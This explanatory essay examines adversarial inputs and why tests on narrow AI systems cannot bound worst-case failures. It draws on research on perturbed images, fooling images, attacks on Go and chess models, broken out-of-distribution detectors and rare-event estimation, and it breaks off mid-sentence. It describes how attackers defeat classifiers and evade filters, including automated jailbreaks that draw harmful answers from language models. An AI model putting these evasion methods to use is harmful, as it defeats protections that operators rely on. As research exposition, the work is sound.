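# Adversarial inputs and the limits of testing narrow AI systems

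## What does it mean to say that a narrow AI system can be tested?

A narrow AI system is a program built for one bounded task, such as sorting photographs or playing Go. Engineers usually judge such a system by trying it on examples of its task and counting the mistakes. This looks straightforward because a bounded task makes examples easy to collect and mistakes easy to recognise.

An adversarial input is one that someone chooses because it makes a system fail. Researchers have found such inputs for systems with excellent test results. Image classifiers that correctly label almost every ordinary photograph make mistakes when an attacker changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Go programs stronger than any human have lost to strategies that amateurs can carry out. Some proposals for building advanced AI safely would limit each system to a narrow task, partly so that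 people can test it. How much these failures weaken those proposals depends on what the tests were supposed to establish.

### Training a classifier and testing it

Suppose a program sorts photographs into ten kinds, such as aeroplanes, cars, birds and cats. Its core is a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable values. The function takes in the colour of every pixel and puts out one of ten labels. The developers set the values using photographs that people have already labelled, rather than writing rules for recognising a cat. They run the photographs through the function, measure how far its output is from the right label, and adjust the values slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds they fix the values, and the result is a trained model.

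A low error on the training photographs proves little, since a model with enough adjustable values can in effect store the answers without picking up anything that carries over to new pictures. So developers set some labelled photographs aside before training starts. These make up the held-out test set. Suppose it contains 10,000 photographs, 1,000 of each kind, and the trained model mislabels 140 of them. Its test error is 1.4 per cent. (All the figures for this classifier are invented.)

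The test error predicts the error rate in use only if the test photographs match the intended distribution, which is the set of inputs the designers expect, each with the frequency at which they expect it. Suppose the classifier will run on a website for pet owners, where 60 per cent of uploads show cats. Suppose also that 50 of the 140 mistakes in the test were on cats, an error rate of 5 per cent, while the other nine kinds had an error rate of 1 per cent each. The expected error on the website is then 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 per cent, more than twice the test figure of 1.4 per cent, even though the model is the same. A fair test would use photographs in the proportions that the website will receive. The error on a few thousand such photographs could then be used to estimate the error on a far larger number, much as an opinion poll uses a sample to estimate the views of a population.

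### Drexler's argument for testing

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made testing part of a larger argument about where AI was heading. Drexler pictured advanced AI as comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of systems that perform tasks for clients, such as translating a document or steering a car, and that include systems for developing new systems. Writers on AI risk had often pictured it instead as a single agent that pursues goals in the world and rewrites itself to become more capable. AI research is itself a bundle of tasks, so developers can automate it piece by piece, and the collection as a whole could come to cover everything people wanted from the single agent. In slides for a workshop that January, Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, explained that comprehensiveness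 plays the role in this model that generality plays in "artificial general intelligence". He meant the model partly as a description of how AI development already worked and partly as advice. Developers have since moved some way in another direction, building single language models that translate, converse and write code, but the argument about testing still applies to any narrow system.

That argument starts from a separation between building a system and using it. A translation service does not need to contain the tools that developed it, and developers can release each version as fixed software that does not keep learning during use. Customers then get the same software that the testers examined. Drexler concludes that stable products made for specific purposes "lend themselves to extensive pre-deployment testing and validation", and describes this as perhaps the most important advantage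 of the separation.

He returns to the subject near the end of the report, where he suggests interim safety guidelines. Developers already try to make their systems behave predictably, and he writes that predictability "contributes to safety even when imperfect". By exploring whole families of designs and tasks, they learn what each kind of system can and cannot do and what surprises to expect from it. A bounded task gives them something definite to check before release and a strong motive to understand how the product might fail. He adds that systems made of distinct parts are easier to test.

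These claims are modest, and Drexler presents them that way. The guidelines were meant for research that he considered free of catastrophic risk at the time, and he says that this sets a low bar for them. He writes elsewhere, about fleets of self-driving cars, that testing before release deals with common errors and later updates deal with rare ones, which implies that some errors survive testing.

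### Average risk and worst-case risk

Two quantities help to pin down what a test can be evidence for. Write *f* for the trained model, *x* for an input and *y*(*x*) for its correct label. A loss *L* puts a number on each answer, and the simplest choice is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. Let *p*(*x*) be the frequency of *x* under the intended distribution. The average risk is the expected loss:

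*A*(*f*) = Σ *p*(*x*) · *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*(*x*)), summed over all inputs *x*.

With the simple loss, this is the error rate, which is 3.4 per cent for the classifier on the pet owners' website. It measures average-case performance, and a held-out test on a fair sample estimates it.

The worst-case risk uses a set of inputs *S* in place of the frequencies:

*W*(*f*, *S*) = max *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*(*x*)), over all *x* in *S*.

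The worst-case risk does not depend on the frequency *p*, so a photograph that appears once in a billion uploads counts as much as one that appears every day. If the model gets that rare photograph wrong, the average risk rises by a billionth, too little for any practical test to detect, but the worst-case risk over a set that contains it can rise from 0 to 1.

The developers need to choose *S* with some care. If *S* is every photograph that visitors might upload, the worst-case risk of the example classifier is 1 because it mislabels some ordinary cats, and that result is of no use to the developers. They can get a more useful number by grading the loss according to the harm each mistake would do, or by picking a smaller set, such as every image that differs from one correctly labelled photograph by no more than a slight change to each pixel. A worst-case risk of 0 over that set would mean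 that no change of that size can make the classifier mislabel the photograph.

The expected loss is an average, so it can never exceed *W*, the largest loss on any input in *S*, whatever frequencies someone assigns to those inputs. It reaches *W* when all the weight falls on a worst input. The designers' frequencies describe visitors who are not trying to break the system. Attackers matter so much because one who has found a worst input, and can submit it at will, puts all the weight on it.

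### The weak claim and the strong claim

"Narrow systems can be tested" can therefore mean two quite different things.

The weak claim is that tests on a narrow system predict its average behaviour. This is plausible, and narrowness helps, because the designers of a photo sorter can describe its ordinary inputs and collect samples. But the prediction is only as good as their picture of the intended distribution, and a system that does well on average can still fail in a rare case that matters a great deal. Drexler gives an example, though he uses it to make a different point. Children chasing balls are rare on roads and common on playgrounds, so a model built from road experience alone may fail to anticipate them.

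The strong claim is that once a system has passed enough tests in a narrow domain, no input in that domain will make it do much worse than the testers saw. The claim presumably rests on the idea that a narrow domain is small, so a large batch of tests more or less covers it.

A classifier with ten possible outputs cannot send an email or order a missile strike, and nobody needs a test to know it. Drexler argues similarly that abilities far from a system's task, such as theorem proving in a vision system, will be reliably absent. This limit on the kinds of thing a system can do is easy to confuse with the strong claim, but it doesn't determine which of the ten labels the classifier will give a particular photograph. If a gate or a brake depends on that label, a wrong one may be dangerous.

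Drexler's remarks on testing do not state the strong claim that testing bounds the worst case, and several of them are hard to reconcile with it. He writes that predictability helps "even when imperfect", and he leaves rare errors to later updates. He also expects developers to find peculiarities that cause unexpected harm, and says that they will study, avoid or tolerate these peculiarities.

Drexler's report lists "adversarial manipulation" among the conventional risks of AI, along with unpredictable failures and criminal use, and says that faster AI development makes all of these more urgent. For models that predict what people will approve of, he suggests a public contest in which participants try to "fool the AI" with difficult cases, so that developers can train on the cases that succeed. He also mentions exercises in which one team attacks a design and another defends it, to be used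 "where appropriate". These are all ways of looking for failures, but he doesn't claim that any of them would find every failure. When he does speak of guarantees, in a passage on computer security, he means operating systems backed by mathematical proofs rather than by good test results.

One of his arguments depends on errors arising by chance. If *N* cars pool their experience, and the developers promptly correct each new error, then the probability that any particular car will run into a given error is at most 1/*N*. With a million cars, that risk is very small. But the argument assumes that an error appears in one car and is then corrected. Someone who deliberately searches for an error and finds one can exploit it in many cars, since they all run the same software, and can keep it secret until many of them are in situations where it would cause harm.

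### What a counterexample refutes

The strong claim is a general rule about narrow systems, so a single counterexample is enough to refute it. The counterexample must be a narrow system that has passed extensive tests but fails on an input the claim covers, and the failure must be worse than the supposed bound allows.

A defender of the rule can dispute any of these. The most natural reply is that the testing was not extensive enough, and sometimes that will be correct. But if "extensive enough" comes to mean "extensive enough to have caught this failure", the rule becomes true by definition and can't help a developer who must decide today whether to release a product. The defender might instead say that the input that caused the failure was never part of the task. That is a legitimate way to narrow the claim, but it gives up any assurance about the excluded inputs, which may be the ones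 an attacker will send.

The weak claim still holds despite all this. Suppose an attacker finds an altered photograph that the pet website's classifier always gets wrong. The forecast of 3.4 per cent error still holds as long as visitors keep uploading what the designers expected. Even if one upload in a hundred were an attack that always worked, the overall error would rise only to about 4.4 per cent (0.99 × 3.4 + 0.01 × 100). An operator who cares about the general quality of the sorting could accept that, but one who uses the same classifier to keep something out could not, because a single success may be all the attacker wants.

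A counterexample does not show that every narrow system is untestable, because some can be tested on every input. A program that plays noughts and crosses, for example, faces only a few thousand positions. If it always responds to a given position in the same way, a tester can try them all, and the tests then bound the worst case because they cover the whole of *S*. A counterexample does show that a system can be narrow and well tested without being safe on every input. Concluding that a particular system is safe on every input therefore requires a further reason, such as a complete check of the inputs or a proof that covers the untested ones.

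## Why does a narrow task not limit what an attacker can submit?

The strong claim assumes that tests can more or less cover a narrow domain. Whether they can depends on which inputs one counts.

### Three sets of inputs, one inside another

A program's accepted inputs are everything it will process. For a program that reads handwritten digits from greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, that means any grid of 784 brightness values, whether or not it looks like anything. The valid inputs are the accepted inputs that belong to the task, which here are images that show a digit, however oddly written. The intended distribution makes only some of these valid inputs likely, namely digits in the handwriting, ink and lighting that the designers expect. Testers draw their samples from these likely inputs, but an attacker can submit any accepted input.

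Engineers who work on safety-critical vision systems draw similar boundaries. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies them to cameras that help aircraft land, distinguishes images that fit the specified operating conditions from images that resemble the training data. An image can fit the conditions, which means the system is supposed to handle it, but still be unlike the training data.

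Each of the 784 pixels in a digit image can take 256 values, so the program accepts 256⁷⁸⁴ different images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. If the developers narrow the task from recognizing all ten digits to telling a 3 from a 7, the number of likely inputs falls to about a fifth, but the program still accepts all 10¹⁸⁸⁸ images. It will label pictures of the other eight digits 3 or 7 because it has no other labels, so narrowing the task increases the number of images that the program can only label incorrectly.

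Go has a much stricter interface. The software refuses illegal moves, so the inputs it accepts are more or less the valid ones. The board has 361 points, and each is empty, black or white, which gives 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 1.74 × 10¹⁷² according to MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia. *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) gives an exact count of the legal positions, roughly 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰. The rules therefore exclude almost 99 per cent of the arrangements but still leave far too many to test. The strongest Go programs learn largely from games against themselves, known as self-play. A program that met a billion new positions every second for a century would see about 3 × 10¹⁸, or around one legal position in 10¹⁵².

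For tasks like these, the counts rule out coverage as a reason to believe the strong claim. They do not prove that any failure exists, because a program that has learned something general can handle positions it has never encountered, as Go programs do in every game.

### Altered, meaningless and unusual inputs

Adversarial inputs come in three kinds, and a defender of the strong claim has a different answer to each.

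An adversarial example is an ordinary input with a slight alteration. Attackers usually compute the alteration using the model itself. The altered input is very close to the inputs the designers expected, and a person would normally give it the same label as the original.

A meaningless input belongs to no class. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced such inputs for a digit-reading network with a test error of only 0.94 per cent. They started from random static and used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly changed images at random and kept those that the network most confidently classified as a particular digit. In fewer than 50 rounds, each run had produced images for every digit, which the network labelled with at least 99.99 per cent confidence even though they still looked like static to a person.

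One explanation is that an image-classifying network learns the boundaries between classes but not what the members of each class look like. The boundaries divide up the whole space of accepted inputs, so the region labeled "7" can be far larger than the part that real sevens occupy. An image deep inside that region gets a confident label even if it is nowhere near a real seven.

They also attacked a network trained on 1.3 million photographs to sort images into 1,000 classes. This network was harder to fool with static. Even after 20,000 rounds, the method produced images that the network classified with 99 per cent confidence for only 45 classes. Images made of regular patterns worked much better, with a median confidence of 88 per cent. The two networks differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the one with the narrower task was certainly not safer.

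The remaining kind of input is valid but unusual. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest around such inputs. The task is about as narrow as image classification gets, since the defender's model only has to label each picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Attackers can inspect the whole model and submit any image, made by any method. They win if the model answers "bird" for a picture that every human judge agrees is plainly a bicycle, or the reverse.

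*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) describes how to make unusual but valid inputs by generating pictures from scratch and keeping those that fool a classifier but not human raters. Some of these pictures also fooled a second classifier that the attack had not targeted, cutting its accuracy by 35.2 per cent. The second classifier had a certificate, a mathematical proof that small alterations to a picture could not change its answers, but the proof did not cover pictures generated from scratch.

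A defender of the strong claim can exclude static because reading static was never the task. The defender can also exclude computed pixel changes because no camera would produce them, though this argument is weaker. Both exclusions leave a narrower but coherent claim. Unusual valid inputs cannot be excluded this way because they are part of the task. A strange Go move is as legal as a familiar one, and a plain picture of a bird is a picture of a bird however it was made. Excluding such inputs because nobody expected them reduces the strong claim to the weak one, which covers only expected inputs.

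### Legal chess moves that lead to illegal replies

Chess allows a clean experiment on unusual valid inputs because its rules determine both which inputs are valid and which replies are wrong. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks only on lists of moves, to predict the next move from the moves so far. They called a network sound if it answers every legal, unfinished game with a legal move, which is a much weaker requirement than playing well.

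They trained the networks on six collections of games. Three were sets of 500,000, 2 million and 10 million games of random legal moves. The other three were 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by the chess program Stockfish against weaker and stronger engines, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The networks trained on the largest collections made legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 per cent of the time on games they had not seen, which is excellent by the usual standard of testing.

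An attacker then played white against each network in 1,000 games, all beginning with moves from the network's training games. The attacker made only legal moves, and won if the network replied with an illegal move or wrongly declared the game over. The researchers compared three attacks with two baselines. The strongest attack tried each legal move and chose the one that led the network to give the highest probability to some illegal reply. Another used a probe, a small extra model that estimates the position of the pieces from the network's internal values, and chose the move that made this estimate least accurate. The third chose the legal move that the network rated least likely. In the baselines, white played either a random legal move or the legal move that the network rated most likely.

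The table gives the percentage of games in which each of two networks broke the rules. Both networks were trained in the standard way to predict the next move.

| How white chose its moves | 10 million random games | 16 million Lichess games | Lichess network, after 60 random legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: most probable illegal reply | 97.2 | about 39 | 86.4 |
| Attack: largest error in the probe | 54.1 | about 6 | 24.5 |
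| Attack: least likely legal move | 51.6 | about 7 | 37.4 |
| Baseline: random legal move | 67.3 | 10.7 | 49.5 |
| Baseline: most likely legal move | 17.2 | 28.7 | 35.1 |

The strongest attack succeeded in 97 to 99 per cent of games against each of the four networks trained on ten million random games. This refutes the strong claim for these networks, because they had passed a large test, every input was valid, and the failure rate in the test did not predict the failure rate under attack.

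Against the network in the first column, the strongest attack produced an illegal move in about 45 per cent of games and a false declaration that the game was over in about 50 per cent. Both break the rules, but the attack's success rate is lower if only illegal moves count. No training game ran past 150 moves, and many of the networks began failing often soon after that point. This makes the weaker attacks look more effective, because their games tend to be long. The strongest attack did not depend on long games, because its games against the first-column network lasted about 52 moves on average after the opening.

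The attack succeeded against the Lichess network in only 39 per cent of games, but this is little evidence that the network resists attackers, because it broke the rules in 43 per cent of games when it simply played both sides by itself from the same openings. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that a network trained on sensible games avoids breaking the rules by steering back towards familiar positions. When they replaced the familiar openings with 60 random legal moves, the success rate of the strongest attack more than doubled, as the last column shows. The network had been relying on familiar inputs, and unfamiliar ones made it more vulnerable even though they were legal.

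These were small networks built for a study, and anyone who deployed one could add ordinary code to block illegal moves, since the rules of chess define them exactly. No similar check can catch a legal blunder, because the rules do not define what makes a move bad.

### What the attacker can see, change and spend

How easily someone can find a damaging input depends on the threat model, a description of what the attacker can see and change and what resources they have. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks partly by what the attacker knows. An attacker with full access, often called white-box access, knows how the model is built and trained and what defences protect it. Few real attackers know this much, and testers assume it mainly to find out how a system performs against the most capable attackers.

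With query access, the attacker only submits inputs and sees the answers, as any customer of an online service can. Some services return confidence scores and others return only a label. Attacks exist for both, and recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The chess attack needs more than a label, because it uses the probabilities that the network gives to possible replies. It took only about 29 seconds per game on a single graphics processor against the first network in the table.

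An attacker who can make few or no queries to the target can attack by transfer. The attacker usually trains a substitute model for the same task, finds inputs that defeat it, and submits them to the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar decision boundaries.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used both query access and transfer. They trained an adversary, a program meant only to defeat KataGo, which plays Go far better than any human. The adversary could place stones or pass like any other player. During training it could also run KataGo's network on any position, but it could not read the network's internal values. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low,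 but the adversary plays so poorly in general that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's game records and used it against several programs without a computer's help.

A threat model also specifies what the attacker may change, which determines the set *S* of inputs used to measure worst-case risk. In the bird-or-bicycle contest, *S* consists of all unambiguous pictures of a bird or a bicycle.

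A narrow task does not remove any of these forms of access. It may even help with transfer, since a substitute for a system that does one thing is presumably easier to train than one for a system that does many.

### Can a filter turn unusual inputs away?

If the system works well on ordinary inputs, an obvious defense is to put a filter in front of it that rejects all other inputs.

Developers usually build such a filter from data, either by training it or by measuring how far an input lies from the training examples. The filter is then a second classifier. It takes the same inputs as the original system, accepts or rejects each one, and can make mistakes like any other classifier. The attacker now needs one input that gets past the filter and fools the system behind it.

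Nguyen and colleagues tried a simple version with their digit reader. They added an eleventh class for fooling images, filled it with images that had already fooled the network, and retrained it. New fooling images again reached 99.99 per cent confidence, and 15 rounds of retraining did not help. The same method helped the network with 1,000 classes, where the median confidence of new fooling images fell from 88 to 12 per cent. They suspect that a network can tell their artificial patterns from photographs more easily than from handwritten digits.

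More elaborate filters have performed badly against attackers who know about them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports ways around ten of them. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) re-examined filters that were supposed to withstand attack and found that almost all did worse than random guessing. *TriScore* (2026) introduces a new filter and tests it with four image classifiers, at a setting where it wrongly rejects 5 per cent of ordinary images. When the attack ignored the filter, 16 to 77 per cent of the attacked images were both misclassified and undetected, depending on the classifier. When the attack also targeted the filter, 86 to 99 per cent were. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), a filter that had caught all of a set of heavily altered images caught none after the attacker took it into account, and the attack still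 succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a good enough detector of altered images would also yield a good classifier of them. Suppose a detector gives the ordinary image *x* its correct label, and for every image within a distance ε of *x* it either gives the correct label or rejects. From this one can build a classifier that never rejects:

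1. Take an image *x′* that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from *x*, and run the detector on it. If the detector gives a label, use that label.
2. If the detector rejects *x′*, search the images within ε/2 of *x′* for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

The search must succeed, because *x* lies within ε/2 of *x′* and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from *x*, so the detector labels it correctly. The new classifier is therefore correct under every alteration up to ε/2.

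The search would take far too long to run in practice. The theorem shows that detecting adversarial inputs is not an easier way to achieve robustness, though it does not show that detection is impossible. Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. Researchers have since broken many of these detectors completely.

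An ideal filter would accept exactly the inputs that the model gets right. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* defines this set of inputs and describes it as purely theoretical, because working it out would require the correct answer for every possible input, and anyone who had those answers would not need the model.

A filter can avoid the weaknesses of a learned classifier if it applies an exact rule. For example, a Go position is legal if every connected group of stones of one colour touches at least one empty point, and a short program can check this without error for any arrangement of stones. But such a filter requires an exact definition of the valid inputs, and most kinds of image don't have one. A rule can check an image's size or file format. Nobody has written a rule for deciding which grids of pixels show a 7, so developers train classifiers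 to do it.

Even a perfect validity rule lets through every valid input, however unusual. All the moves in the chess attacks were legal, so a legality filter would not have removed any of them. To stop them, the filter would have to reject unusual inputs, which would again require a learned filter and would also turn away honest users with rare inputs. Brown and colleagues limited such rejections in their contest by requiring each model to answer correctly on at least 80 per cent of a set of ordinary pictures. A photo sorter can pass the pictures it rejects to a person, but a Go program that refuses to move in a strange position loses the game, and a self-driving car that meets a strange scene at speed still has to steer or brake.

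## What can a finite number of tests show about the worst case?

Testing a system on a fair sample of inputs gives an estimate of its average failure rate, but the estimate doesn't show which inputs fail or how hard they are to find.

### A run of tests without a failure

Write *q* for the system's unknown failure rate on the intended distribution. A tester draws *n* inputs independently from that distribution. The system passes each test with probability 1 − *q*, so it passes all of them with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a clean run unlikely. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this probability to 5 per cent:

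(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* · ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, which gives *q* ≈ 3/*n*. If 10,000 tests all pass, the failure rate is below about 0.03 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This means that if the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in twenty runs of 10,000 tests would finish without a failure. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the bound rises to 0.046 per cent.

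Drug researchers use the same bound when a trial turns up no cases of a suspected side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the bound as a regulatory requirement. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no cases does not show that the drug never causes the effect. The bound only limits how common the effect can be among patients like those in the trial.

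The calculation depends on how the tester chose the inputs. Ten thousand near-copies of one photograph are not 10,000 independent tests. If the developers change the model after a failure, the tester has to restart the count, because the earlier passes came from a different model. Because *q* is an average risk, the bound puts almost no limit on the worst case.

### An attacker needs only one failing input

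Suppose a website uses an image classifier to block a prohibited kind of picture, and the classifier has passed 10,000 tests without a failure. The operator can expect at most about 3 wrong answers in every 10,000 ordinary uploads. Then an attacker finds one prohibited picture that the classifier lets through. The classifier is fixed software that gives the same answer to the same input, so its failure rate is 100 per cent when the attacker keeps uploading that picture.

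When *q* is tiny, the overall failure rate is roughly the attacker's share of all uploads, so improving the classifier on ordinary pictures hardly changes that rate.

An attacker who finds a failure doesn't have to search for it again. If a system fails on 0.03 per cent of ordinary inputs, someone trying such inputs would need about 3,300 attempts on average to find a failure. If the rate were one in a billion, they would need a billion attempts on average, and a run of 10,000 tests would miss the flaw 99.999 per cent of the time. But attackers usually use the system's answers to guide their search, which tends to take far fewer queries.

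An operator can make resubmission slightly harder by blocking exact copies of a known bad picture, but the attacker can change a few pixels and check that the new version still works. Adding randomness to the system's answers also helps only a little. If an input causes an error one time in ten, the attacker succeeds after ten tries on average.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

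Even with no attacker, some systems need failure rates far lower than tests can show. Engineers ran into this problem with aircraft software decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, because a critical system that only just met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

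In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated how long the testing would take. It assumed that the probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹, or about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. A single copy of software that just met this standard would run for 1.1 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

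The 3/*n* bound gives a similar answer. Flight software may take in ten inputs per second, or 360,000 in ten hours, so its failure rate per input must be below about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 10¹⁵ tests without a failure.

Finding and fixing errors does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli looked at a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aircraft standard, and finding the last of those errors would take about 340,000 years. Common errors show up early, so each remaining error takes longer to find, and fixing it reduces the average failure rate by less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000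 years of running. Ordinary users can tolerate such a fault, but an attacker who knows what triggers it can cause the error deliberately.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered how confident an observer can be in a program when all they know is that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. Under their model of such ignorance, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer can give the program an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To give it an even chance of running for a billion hours without failing, the observer must first see it do so for a billion hours, or have strong reasons for confidence before testing starts.

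A good record with earlier products gives only limited reason to expect the next one to meet its target. If a development method has succeeded in all of *n* previous projects, and the observer started with no knowledge of its success rate, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a one in twelve chance that the next product misses its target, which is far too high when the target is a failure rate of one in a billion.

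Testing is more practical for systems that receive few inputs and run quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives only one input per day and each test takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing would be enough to expect a failure at the aircraft standard. At one input per month, it would take 16 days. Many AI systems meet both conditions, and their owners can test thousands of copies in parallel. But testers also need a way to check each answer. A program can check whether a chess move is legal, whereas showing that a photo classifier fails less than once in a billion photographs would take about three billion photographs with reliable labels.

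All these figures are also valid only if the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers had no way to test software in one environment and predict its reliability in another. An attacker's arrival changes the environment in this way.

### Cheaper estimates of rare failures

Researchers have since found ways to estimate small failure rates with far fewer tests. One of the main techniques, subset simulation, comes from structural engineering. It breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones:

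1. Draw a batch of random inputs and score each one by how close it seems to a failure.
2. Keep the tenth with the highest scores, and generate a new batch of inputs that score at least as high as these.
3. Repeat until the scores reach the level that counts as a failure, then multiply the fractions together.

Five rounds that each keep a tenth of the inputs correspond to a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that measuring such a probability takes about 100,000 tests, compared with 10 million for plain random testing. The saving grows as the event becomes rarer, because the number of tests that subset simulation needs rises with the number of rounds. By the same formula, checking the aircraft standard of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input would take about 300,000 tests instead of 10¹⁵.

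The saving depends on how good the score is. Engineers used to design the score by hand for each problem, which required them to know roughly what failures look like. Wang, Dong and colleagues compute it from labelled examples of failures and non-failures. They tested this on handwritten digits with random changes to the pixels. They measured the true failure rate by brute force, using a million random changes per image, and it averaged 0.403 per cent. Their estimates came within about 0.001 percentage points of this, while an older form of subset simulation gave 0.96 per cent.

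This is a good result, but a rate of 0.4 per cent is not very rare, and the method has to start from known failures. If a system also fails in a different way that nobody has seen, the score may not single out those inputs. The mathematical guarantee is also less useful for safety, because it limits how far the estimate is likely to exceed the true probability, whereas a safety engineer worries more about an estimate that is too low.

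Much recent work concerns language models, whose developers worry about rare harmful answers that a very large number of users will eventually encounter. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) let a model generate many partial answers and sample more from those that seem likely to lead to the rare event. Their method needs no extra training and estimates the probability more efficiently than plain sampling.

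These methods make the weak claim about testing much easier to support. They help less with the strong claim, because a probability still describes inputs or answers that arise by chance. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) therefore separates estimating the probability of failure on a fixed input from searching for inputs that cause failures.

Wang, Dong and colleagues account for attackers by assuming that a fraction η of a language model's users are hostile. In their experiments, an automated attack got a harmful answer in 5 to 25 per cent of cases at each turn of the conversation. If one user in a thousand is an attacker, the failure rate across all users is about 0.005 to 0.025 per cent. This helps an operator estimate how many harmful answers to expect, but the failure rate for an attacker is still 5 to 25 per cent at each turn.

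### How rare errors can lie close to every input

In spaces with many dimensions, a system can have a low failure rate and still make errors on inputs very close to ordinary ones, so an attacker may need to change an input only slightly to cause an error.

A 28 by 28 image has 784 pixels, so it can be represented as a point in 784 dimensions. A point drawn from the standard Gaussian distribution in that space has 784 coordinates, each drawn separately from the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The square of each coordinate averages 1, so the squared length of the point averages 784, and its typical length is √784 = 28.

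Suppose the system fails on every point whose first coordinate is above 3.09. The bell curve puts 0.1 per cent of points there, so the failure rate is 0.1 per cent. Half of all points have a first coordinate above 0, and each of these is at most 3.09 away from a failure. An attacker can therefore turn at least half of all points into failures with a change only 11 per cent as long as the points themselves. A change of that length, spread evenly over all the coordinates, would alter each one by 0.11.

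One might hope to push the errors further away by arranging them differently, but a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality rules this out. Of all regions with a given probability, a region on one side of a flat boundary, like the one above, has the fewest points near it. Let Φ(*z*) be the probability that a number from the bell curve is below *z*. If the error region has probability μ, the points within distance *r* of it have a total probability of at least

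Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + *r*).

For μ = 0.001, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −3.09, so the expression equals Φ(0), or one half, at a distance of *r* = 3.09. It reaches 99 per cent at *r* = 5.42. The table combines the expression with the 3/*n* bound.

| Probability of the error region | Clean tests needed to rule out a higher rate | Distance within which at least half of all points lie | Distance as a share of typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
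| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2.33 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3.09 | 11% |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.75 | 17% |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 6.00 | 21% |

Going from 3,000 clean tests to 3 billion lowers the bound on the failure rate by a factor of a million but less than doubles the distance. This is because a point's length of 28 comes from hundreds of small contributions, while in any single direction nearly all points lie within a few units of the centre. A short step in the right direction can therefore move a point past almost the whole distribution. A random step of the same length is spread over all directions and hardly moves the point in that one, so random testing rarely finds the error.

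### The sphere experiments

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) tested whether trained networks behave like this, using an artificial task with a known right answer for every input. Each input was a point in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The network had to identify which sphere the point was on.

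"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres. After training on 50 million random points, the network made no errors on 20 million more, which puts its failure rate on such points below about 1.5 in 10 million by the 3/*n* bound. The researchers then searched for errors by starting from a random point and moving it step by step in the direction that most increased the network's loss, while keeping it on its own sphere. On the inner sphere, the errors they found were on average 0.18 from the starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

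This is a clear counterexample to the strong claim. The task is extremely narrow, and the network passed a very large test. Every input in the attack was valid because it lay exactly on one of the spheres. All points on a sphere are equally likely, so these inputs were no more unusual than any others, and a filter for unusual inputs would not have caught them.

A second, simpler network shows how such errors arise. After a suitable rotation of the input, it computes

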